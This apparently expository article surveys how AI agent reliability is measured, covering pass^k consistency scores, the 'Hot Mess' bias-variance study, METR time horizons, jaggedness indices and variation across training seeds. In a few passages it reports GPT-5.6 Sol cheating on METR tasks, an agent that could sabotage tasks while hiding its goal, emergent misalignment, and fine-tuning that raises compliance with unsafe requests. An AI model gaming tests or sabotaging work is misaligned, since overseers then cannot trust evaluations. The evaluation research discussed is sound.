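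*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found a similar pattern for Sonnet 4.6 on 87 professional tasks with five runs each. Overall, 19.3% of runs passed. The agent passed at least once (pass@5) on 27.6% of tasks and every time (pass^5) on 13.8%, so it did not pass every time on half of the tasks it solved at least once. If every task had the same 19.3% chance of passing, pass@5 would be 66% and pass^5 would be 0.03%. Differences between tasks made up 78% of the variance in scores, and most of the remaining 22% came from a minority of unstable tasks.

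The study also compared five models on 50 tasks with five runs each. It counted a task as varied if its results did not all fall in the same band (pass, partial credit or fail).

| Model | Tasks that varied | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 10–31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 13–35% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% | 14–37% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 18–42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 33–60% |

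The intervals for the four steadiest models overlap heavily, so their order is unreliable. The figure for Sonnet is also less certain than it seems. The researchers drew these 50 tasks from a set of 87, and in separate runs on the 87, only 25% of tasks varied under the same configuration. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks should have varied, but 23 did. Five runs are evidently too few to show whether a given task is stable.

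Newer models were not steadier on this benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5's results varied between runs on 38% of the tasks, compared with 22% for Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 command-line tasks, however, Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5. Of the 180 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench, 68 came from tasks where at least one of the five runs failed, including 21 of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 passes.

### A score for consistency, and what it counts

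Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that they could compare across models and over time. They took 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each five times on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks. For task $t$ with observed success rate $\hat p_t$, their *outcome consistency* over $T$ tasks is

$$\frac{(2\hat p_1-1)^2 + (2\hat p_2-1)^2 + \cdots + (2\hat p_T-1)^2}{T}.$$

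A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Since $(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$, the measure is one minus four times the average variance within tasks. It ranks systems with the same average success in the same order as pass^2.

A task that an agent always fails has $\hat p_t = 0$ and gets a consistency score of 1, the same as a task it always solves, so an agent that fails every task is rated perfectly consistent. GAIA grades its tasks by difficulty, and Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on the harder ones. Those models probably failed the harder tasks every time. Repeated failure may also partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The researchers suggest a different reason, that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary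 more between runs.

Models with different accuracy are therefore difficult to compare on consistency. If an agent has the same success rate on every task, and that rate rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, its true consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 and then returns to 0.64, even though the agent improves throughout. Pass^k avoids this because constant failure scores zero, but it mixes consistency with capability. With only five runs, the consistency score is also biased slightly upward, so a pure coin-flip agent would score about 0.2 instead of 0.

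Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, and by more than the small gains in overall reliability described earlier. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. The overall reliability score also covers robustness to changes in wording, tools and data formats, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. The gap between the accuracy and reliability gains therefore reflects more than differences between repeated runs. One part of the reliability score, the match between average confidence and average success, improved noticeably. Most of these runs used temperature 0 where the model allowed it, which may make agents look steadier than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

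### Does reliability follow from capability?

Until accuracy reaches 100%, reliability is worth measuring separately, because it matters whether a model fails the same tasks every time, like system C, or fails unpredictably, like system D. One objection is that a capable enough model will also be reliable, since a model that always succeeds is consistent by definition. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but consider it of little practical use, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and they expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

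The variance identity partly supports both sides. The variance within tasks can't exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which shrinks to zero as average success approaches 100%, so capability eventually forces consistency. But how close to 100% average success must be depends on the number of runs. At 99% average success, the chance that a task works 100 times in a row could be as high as 99%, if the same 1% of tasks account for all the failures, or as low as 37%, if every task fails 1% of the time. A firm that runs each task daily would notice the difference within a few months.

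### Why runs of the same task differ

Randomness in choosing words does not explain all of the variation between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it from three smaller models by setting the temperature to 0, and also controlled for a known source of variation in the software. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three still did worse on pass^3 than on a single run. Small changes in the environment can also make an agent act differently. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, pass^3 for Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 61.2% to 55.7%.

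Unclear instructions were another cause. An agent may interpret a vague request differently on each attempt, and the grader accepts only some of the reasonable interpretations. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the grader would check. Pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Sonnet. For Kimi, average success rose by almost 5 points but pass^3 by only 2.5, so it gained more occasional successes than dependable ones.

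Feedback during the task had a larger effect. When a simulated user told the agent what was wrong after a failed attempt and allowed up to five retries, Kimi's pass^3 rose from 35.7% to 63.4%. When the simulated user said only that the attempt had failed, pass^3 reached 49.6%. These figures are optimistic for ordinary use, because the simulated user had access to the benchmark's evaluation. They show that retries help more when an agent can learn from the previous attempt. The formula for pass@k leaves this out because it assumes that attempts are independent.

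An agent's results can also vary because it chooses a different plan each time. The researchers gave each agent a plan based on its earlier successes and failures, then revised the plan after another set of runs. When added to the clarified instructions, the plans raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, but Sonnet's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. The researchers suspect that the feedback was incomplete for Sonnet, which tends to work through code whose effects are hard to see on the screen.

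### Systematic and random errors

Pass-or-fail grading treats all failures alike. An agent that gives the same wrong answer every time and one that gives a new wrong answer every time both have a success rate of zero and perfect outcome consistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, separate these cases by splitting error into two parts:

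$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of the answers around that average. The study defines *incoherence* as the share of error due to variance. For a multiple-choice question, one can code each option as 1 if chosen and 0 if not, and use squared error. With this measure, an agent that always picks the same wrong option has an incoherence of 0, while one that picks at random among three wrong options has an incoherence of one third.

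Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety evaluations. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. On easy tasks, this share was smaller for larger models, but on hard tasks it stayed level or grew with model size. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate an optimisation procedure, and bias fell faster than variance as the models got bigger. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

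Combining several answers reduces variance, as the study confirmed, but does not reduce bias. If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of five answers is right 68% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting doesn't require anyone to recognise the best answer, but it is of little use for actions that an agent can't undo, such as sending a payment.

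*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that long reasoning and incoherence go together but questions the explanation. Hägele and colleagues had compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question, with 30 attempts per question, because harder questions might cause both long reasoning and incoherence. The critique replies that a short argument may make only one or two options look plausible, while longer arguments can support more. Answers would then vary more after long reasoning because of the questions, whatever model was answering. This seems a fair objection to any claim about cause, but a user who only wants to know when to expect varied answers can still rely on the correlation.

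RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects to the word "incoherence", because readers will take it in its ordinary sense, and argues that the experiments don't justify conclusions about future alignment. The measure of incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise because variance has grown or because bias has shrunk, and it doesn't reflect total error. One critic asked whether a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, answered that this would be a much better position to be in. He also expects measured trends in bias and variance to predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments do.

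*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the variance share combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The measure also needs a known correct answer, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't directly test for a hidden aim. An agent that sabotaged its task in a different way on each run could have a high variance share while pursuing the same goal every time.

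## Equal time horizons with different reliability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks new models and gives their horizons at 50% and 80% success. People usually quote the 50% horizon, but two models with the same 50% horizon can differ widely in how often they fail on short tasks and succeed on long ones.

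A time horizon measures task length by the time a person would need. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. METR (2026) has tried to correct this misreading.

### The horizon is a median and the slope is a spread

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an automatic check passes or fails each attempt. To find the length of a task, METR pays skilled people to do it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no successful human time, a researcher estimates the length. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to its success rate, using the logarithm of task length. In a note on its modelling assumptions from March, METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

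$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability of success on a task of length $t$. METR chooses the values of $h_{50}$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to tasks that have many close relatives in the set. At $t = h_{50}$ the success rate is one half, so $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

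$$t_p = h_{50}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

We can treat each attempt as having a random breaking point $T$, where the model succeeds if the task is shorter than $T$. Then $p(t)$ is the exceedance probability $P(T > t)$, and $h_{50}$ is the median of $T$. The logarithm of $T$ has a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution with slightly heavier tails. Its standard deviation is about $1.81/\beta$, so $1/\beta$ measures spread here as $\sigma$ did for the lognormal costs. A flatter curve means a wider spread in $T$, which includes variation across both tasks and runs.

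The table shows two hypothetical models with a 50% horizon of four hours.

| Task length | Flat model (β = 0.6) | Steep model (β = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 87% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 30% | 16% |
| 40 hours | 20% | 6% |

The steep model is better on every task shorter than four hours and worse on every longer one. Its 80% horizon is 76 minutes, compared with 24 minutes for the flat model. A firm that wants ten-minute jobs done without supervision would choose the steep model, which fails about one job in 46, while the flat model fails about one in eight. But the flat model is more worrying if the concern is a week-long cyberattack, because it succeeds about three times as often on 40-hour tasks.

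### Two models that changed places

In METR's results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer 50% time horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but a shorter 80% horizon. Both models were released in November 2025. On METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest METR had published, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. METR's evaluation report gave Codex-Max a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR later gave its 80% horizon as 32 minutes. METR attributed the large gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons to a flatter success curve.

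The table adds two earlier OpenAI models, using METR figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected. The slopes follow from the two horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.58 |

The curves for Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 cross at a task length of about 46 minutes, where both models succeed about 74% of the time. On an eight-hour task, the formula predicts a 43% chance of success for Opus 4.5 and 28% for Codex-Max. A similar reversal probably occurred earlier in 2025. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon.

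METR's estimates clearly show the reversal, but it is less certain that the models really differed in this way. METR's 95% intervals for the 50% horizon overlap heavily, running from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5 and from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for Codex-Max. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so a direct comparison of the two models on the tasks they both attempted might be more precise.

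The five-minute difference at 80% is also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. All four models in the table have 80% horizons within or just outside this range, where a small change in ability can move the horizon a long way.

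### Why the slope is hard to measure

METR's original fit also made the curves too flat because it mistakenly penalized large values of β. The penalty lowered 80% horizons in general and raised the 50% horizons of strong models, by up to 20% for recent ones. METR removed the penalty in March 2026, but the published figures for Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max date from before then.

Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve too. The logistic curve puts success on very short tasks close to 100%, so a few failures there can pull the whole fit towards a smaller β. METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing its results on all tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered results were strictly better.

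The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. These errors make the curve look flatter than it is, because tasks recorded as equally long have different true lengths. Suppose the breaking points are lognormal, the true lengths are evenly spread on the log scale, and every recorded length has the error that METR found in researchers' estimates, with a log-scale spread of 1.05. Variances add, so removing this error reduces the log-scale spread for Opus 4.5 from 2.82 to 2.61 and raises its 80% horizon from 27 minutes to 32. But it also raises the 80% horizon of Codex-Max from 32 minutes to 42, so errors in task length do not explain why the two models changed places.

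METR's strongest evidence against such reversals comes from fitting different types of curve with one family of similar tasks left out, then predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models gave the best predictions. If the slopes really are equal, the curves never cross and the 50% horizon ranks models correctly at every success rate. The result doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, since a real difference can be too small to be worth estimating from about 230 tasks. But evaluators should be cautious about choosing one model over another because its curve is steeper.

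### Constant and falling failure rates

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler model in 2025. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work that the task would take a human. Success then falls exponentially with task length, like the amount of a radioactive substance over time:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h_{50}}.$$

If a system's success rate falls exponentially with task length, its 50% horizon is the half-life. One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task may be a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each step has the same chance of failure, doubling the number of steps squares the probability of success.

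If an agent's failure rate is constant, its 50% horizon determines its reliability at every task length. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1.4% of it. Two agents with the same 50% horizon would therefore be equally reliable at every length.

The published horizons do not fit a constant failure rate well. A half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR reported. The gaps are smaller for the other models, with predictions of 52 minutes for Codex-Max (32 reported), 44 for GPT-5 (25 reported) and 30 for o3 (20 reported). Part of the shortfall may come from the penalty in METR's fit, but the reported value is below the prediction for all four models. They fail more often on short tasks than their 50% horizons would suggest under a constant rate.

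A Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machines, allows the failure rate to change with length:

$$p(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

Here λ sets the scale and $k$ sets the shape. If $k = 1$, the rate is constant and the curve is Ord's. If $k$ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to the METR data, according to METR's note. For Opus 4.5, a Weibull curve through the two published horizons has $k = 0.48$. Quadrupling a task's length then reduces success about as much as doubling it would under a constant rate. Success falls from 80% at 27 minutes to about 65% at 108 minutes, while a constant rate starting from 80% would reduce it to 41%.

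A falling average failure rate is compatible with Ord's account of each task as a chain of steps. If each kind of task has its own constant failure rate, most successes on long tasks come from the kinds with low rates. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty can therefore produce the slower decline, as it can with repeated attempts at mathematics problems.

GPT-5's results show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that, of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each task, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. A 50% horizon therefore covers a mix of tasks that a model reliably completes, reliably fails, or completes only some of the time.

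### Extrapolating to 99%

A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work. Gary Marcus made this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. He noted that there are no data for success rates of 95% or 99%, and that a 50% standard does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI.

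If we fill the gap by extending a fitted curve, the answer depends heavily on which curve we choose. Every curve below except the first passes through both published horizons for Opus 4.5.

| Curve for Opus 4.5 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Lognormal | 27 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Log-logistic (METR's) | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |
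| Log-logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 27 minutes | 2.3 seconds |

The three ordinary curves that fit both points give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of ten. The curves have similar shapes in the middle but different tails, which the two published points don't determine. The curve in the last row comes from another experiment, in which METR assumed that a model fails at least one time in 200 even on trivial tasks. Under that assumption, there is no 99.9% horizon, because the model succeeds at most 99.5% of the time on tasks of any length.

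These values are all extrapolated rather than measured. METR's comparison of curves does not show which extrapolation is right, since the Weibull and most of the logistic curves predicted the omitted tasks about equally well. Fithian's flat region adds to the uncertainty because every curve has to pass through it between the 80% and 99% horizons.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Even a model that never failed would have to complete about 300 different tasks of similar length before we could be 95% confident that it succeeds on at least 99% of such tasks. METR's whole set has 228 tasks, which range in length from seconds to more than 20 hours.

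METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons because the trends for those two have been very similar. That similarity is reasonable evidence about the growth rate, and it agrees with the finding that a common slope predicts best. But it gives little information about the current 99% horizon, and a buyer who needs 99% reliability would have to know whether that is 2 seconds or 25 seconds.

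### Where measurement stands

The longest horizons exceed the range of METR's tasks. In METR's March note, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for the 50% figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Readings of METR's chart put its 80% horizon at about three to four hours, with the higher figure coming from Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

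METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used for these results. That set, which METR (2026) introduced in January, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. No task is longer than 30 hours. With so few long tasks, a handful can change a model's result. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well.

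METR's June result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a different weakness, because it depends on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. METR does not consider the figures robust. Reviewers can change a run's score if they decide that the model exploited the test instead of doing the task, so the horizon partly reflects their judgement about what counts as success.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR released on 20 November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should help to estimate the success curve for long tasks, but they will not help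 much to estimate reliability on short ones.

More accurate measurements of how long tasks take humans might change the time horizons more than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%, and that a systematic error in the times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

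OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we place each range at its midpoint on a log scale and draw METR's curve through each month's two points, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes because the curve flattens (β falls from 1.0 to 0.66).

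This calculation is rough because it uses two points per month and the 80% horizons are well below the shortest tasks in those points. But Naam also finds slow growth at 80% in OpenAI's data, and puts the October figure at 16 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Those adjustments also affect the slope, because if researchers sometimes ask for things that no agent could do, some failures on short tasks are due to the requests, and the agent's own curve is steeper than the measured one.

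## Spread between domains and between training runs

Because METR's tasks are mostly technical, a model's time horizon is weak evidence of how it would do in medicine or customer service. An average over many domains is broader, but it doesn't show how the model's ability varies between them. The average also usually comes from a single trained model, and a second model trained with the same recipe might behave differently.

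### Jaggedness

Researchers call a model *jagged* if it performs at expert level on some difficult tasks but fails at some tasks that most people find easy. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines jaggedness by comparison with people. A model counts as smooth if it is above the human average by the same amount on every task, or below it by the same amount on every task.

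They express the model's score $x_i$ on task $i$ as a number of standard deviations from the human average:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation among people. They cap $z_i$ at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result doesn't swamp the rest. The values for all $N$ tasks make up the model's *jaggedness profile*, and their standard deviation is its *jaggedness index*:

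$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}.$$

In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, so its mean is 0.49 and its $J$ is 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro is 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human average on the same tasks, which gives a mean of 1.38 and a $J$ of 0.91. It is better on both tasks, and its performance is more even because it improved more on the puzzles. With only two tasks, $J$ is half the gap between the two scores, so the example illustrates the method but is little evidence about Gemini.

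The result depends on the list of tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest listing cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the jobs people use the models for. Practical skills are the easiest for a buyer to interpret, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them, and anyone making a shorter list has to judge what to leave out.

### Equal averages and one danger line

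The table gives the profiles of three imaginary systems. Suppose an evaluator considers a system dangerous if it scores above 2 at cyberattack.

| Domain | System U | System V | System W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Customer service | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Medicine | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cyberattack | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
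| Jaggedness index | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only V crosses the line, though all three systems have the same average. The jaggedness index distinguishes U from the others but not V from W, because swapping the scores of two domains changes neither the average nor the standard deviation. Unequal weights would separate V from W, but as long as other domains have some weight, low scores there could still offset a high score at cyberattack.

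An index could detect V if it took the largest amount by which any domain exceeds its danger line, but it would then no longer measure overall ability. It is simpler to report each dangerous domain separately, with the probability of passing its danger line. The cap on $z_i$ is also a problem, because if the danger line were at 4, a capped profile would show 3 both for a system just below the line and for one far above it.

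Some harms, however, depend on more than a system's highest score. Morris and colleagues point out that complex catastrophic actions usually need several skills together, and that a very jagged system may depend on people to fill its gaps. If an attack required a score of at least 0.8 in all five domains, only U could carry it out alone. A high $J$ can therefore be alarming when a harm needs one skill and reassuring when it needs many. Morris and colleagues leave the index's relation to real risks for later research.

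Measures of bad behaviour have the same weakness. *Fine-tuning* a model (training it further) on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated requests, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often had very different rates of each kind.

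Even a score for one domain is an average over tasks that may differ widely. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that errors are often local, so a model can answer one prompt correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. Reporting scores by domain helps only if the domains are narrow enough to separate such cases.

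### How weights and scales create equality

U, V and W have equal averages only because every domain has the same weight. If cyberattack counted double, V would average 1.33, U 1.00 and W 0.92. In general, with weights $w_i$, the difference between two systems' averages is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - y_i).$$

If one system scores higher than another in some domains and lower in others, the choice of positive domain weights can make their averages equal or put either system first. If it scores higher in every domain, its average is higher with any positive weights.

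Changing the scale can have the same effect as changing the weights. Suppose one system scores 80% in medicine and 60% in law, and another scores 60% in medicine and 80% in law. Both average 70%. Suppose also that ordinary adults average 60% in both fields, with a standard deviation of 10 points in medicine and 20 in law. In human standard deviations, the first system averages 1.0 and the second 0.5, because dividing by $\sigma_i$ gives a point in medicine twice the weight of a point in law. Comparing the systems with experts instead of ordinary adults would change every $\sigma_i$, and with it the implicit weights.

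Evaluators sometimes set weights without intending to. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, gives nine metrics equal weight. A language model does the scoring for six of them, so its judgments make up two thirds of the total score. When the researchers gave those six metrics as a group the same weight as the three calculated ones, only one of the 78 pairs among the 13 models changed order (a rank correlation of 0.974). In *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for building data dashboards, giving every topic equal weight swapped the ranks of two of the eight models, whose results already overlapped.

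These checks are reassuring about a leaderboard as a whole, but less so about systems that are nearly tied, because the closer two averages are, the more their order depends on the weights. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which scores how models change register in response to a prompt, found that the same four models ranked in the top four under every combined score it tried, but their order varied. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first under the published weights, while Gemma 3 27B ranked first when one component was used alone.

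### The same recipe with different seeds

In the BERT experiment described at the start, 100 copies of a model had almost the same scores on the standard test but very different scores on a harder one. The copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of it and in the order of the training examples.

McCoy and colleagues also compared the copies' individual answers on the standard test, where two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. The harder test, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which a shortcut fails, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. Accuracy was fairly steady across copies in five of the six main HANS categories, but it ranged from 5% to 55% in the sixth, where this word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. The researchers think that many solutions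 fit the training data about equally well, and that chance determines which one a training run reaches.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data, so that some fail and others don't. A flaw that the recipe produces in every model would instead make them all fail alike. To detect underspecification, the researchers retrained models with new seeds and gave them *stress tests*, each of which checks a particular behaviour that users will depend on.

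| Models | Standard test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers (ResNet-50) | accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | pixelated images: accuracy 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 100 BERT models, sentence similarity | correlation with human ratings 0.87 to 0.90 | gender correlation 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 BERT models, pronouns | accuracy 96.0% to 96.5% | gender correlation 0.26 to 0.51 |

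The gender correlation measures how closely a model's associations between professions and gender follow the real share of women in each profession. The models had almost the same accuracy, but some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. Some stress tests showed little variation; on brightened images, for example, the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was only 0.3 points.

Some of the spread between seeds comes from the finite size of the test set. Two models with the same true accuracy usually get different examples wrong, so their scores on a finite test differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of such examples. For the larger model the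 figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its spread came from differences in true accuracy between runs.

### Newer language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in modern language models across 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five model sizes. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement between seeds on individual questions was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and the training error had jumped during each.

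Larger models may vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grow more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models do not. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives partial support. The researchers reset the last layer of Qwen2.5 models 80 times and retrained them on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned the answer format, and the other did at least as well as guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format every time at 10%, but its runs split in the same way when exam questions were scarcer. Greater size therefore seems to have shifted the instability to a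 lower share of exam questions, not eliminated it.

Some large fine-tuned models still vary widely between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds for a 35-billion-parameter model trained three times to reason in Greek, which is larger than the effect of any recipe change tested. Three runs are too few to measure this spread well, and the 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

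In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, the amount of variation between training runs depends on what researchers measure. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that three large runs differed by only about 0.02 in their estimated final performance. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far a model's behaviour depends on its stated reasoning. Three runs that rewarded accuracy gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The mean for a different reward was only 0.056 higher, so a researcher with one run of each could easily have misjudged which reward was better.

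Averaging over benchmarks can make training look steadier than it is. *SCALER* (2026) reports three reinforcement-learning runs whose averages over five benchmarks were between 39.7 and 40.5. On AIME24, a mathematics contest, the same runs scored between 12.9 and 15.8. The variation on individual benchmarks largely cancelled in the average. If the five benchmarks varied independently, their published standard deviations would give the average a standard deviation of 0.39, close to the reported 0.32.

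### Seeds and safety

Safety behaviour also varies between seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on ordinary instructions and answers, with safety-related questions removed, then gave them 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the model comply more often in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed, though some of that gap probably came from randomness in its answers.

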